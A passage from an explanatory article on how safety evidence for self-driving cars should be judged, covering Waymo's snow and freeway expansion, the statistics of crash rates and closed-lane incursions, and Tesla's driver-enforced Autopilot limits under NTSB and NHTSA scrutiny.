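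These are reasonable steps, and the last one reflects the fact that "snow" is too broad a category to permit or exclude as a whole. But Waymo gives only one figure for its experience in snow, "tens of thousands of miles", and no results. Suppose people driving in snow have four injury crashes per million miles. A company would need about 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do better. After 50,000 such miles, it could only rule out rates above 60 per million, 15 times the human rate.

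Waymo also writes that its system learned from these miles. Any miles its engineers used for training can't serve as an independent test. The case that the cars can drive safely in snow therefore has to rest largely on simulation and closed-course tests, and on evidence that these reproduce the dangers of real snow.

Waymo's much larger record in its old domain can't fill this gap. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* notes that these figures focus on surface streets, so they are good evidence about such streets in the cities where Waymo operated. Freeways have fewer pedestrians and much higher speeds, which change both the kinds of error and their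 consequences.

If a company adds the new miles to the old ones, the average can hide a difference in safety between them. Suppose its cars have 0.02 serious crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.4 on freeways, while human drivers have 0.25 on both. If 5% of the miles are on freeways, the fleet's overall rate is 0.039. The company could correctly report 84% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, even though its cars' rate on freeways is 60% higher than that of human drivers.

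Crash counts may also reveal a danger too late. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, so the incidents did not affect its crash rate. The DMV acted on the incursions themselves because a car among road workers can kill someone.

To judge the repair, a regulator would need to know how many closed freeway lanes the cars encountered. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, so the 11 incidents amount to roughly one in every 260,000 trips over those weeks, but most trips do not involve a closed freeway lane. If the cars passed 10,000 closures in that time, the rate would be about one in 900 closures, and if they passed 1,000, about one in 90.

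Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter. Seven cars with the same software passing the same row of cones on the same evening would not count as seven independent encounters. Tests with specialists behind the wheel can supply this evidence at less risk, provided Waymo counts each incursion a specialist had to prevent.

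### Limits left to the driver

Tesla stated a domain for its driver-assistance systems but left drivers to enforce it. The owner's manual described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. The fatal crashes near Williston and at Delray Beach both happened on roads where other traffic could cross.

After the first crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers enforce such limits themselves, but it can't order a company to act. The board recorded after the Delray Beach crash that Tesla believed operational design domain limits did not apply to this kind of system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This argument has some merit, since a driver who is watching the road can respond to things missing from any list of conditions, but it holds only if drivers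 keep watching, and the board had found that Autopilot's checks on their attention were inadequate.

NHTSA, which does have the power to require repairs, later reached a similar conclusion. After a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The update added warnings and checks, including when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but did not confine it to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received it.

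Tesla could have enforced the restriction on road type with the same kind of map check that keeps Waymo's cars off freeways. A restriction on visibility is harder to enforce. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigators wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond appropriately. A driver can't reliably make that judgement for the system, because a person may see well enough through glare that blinds the camera.
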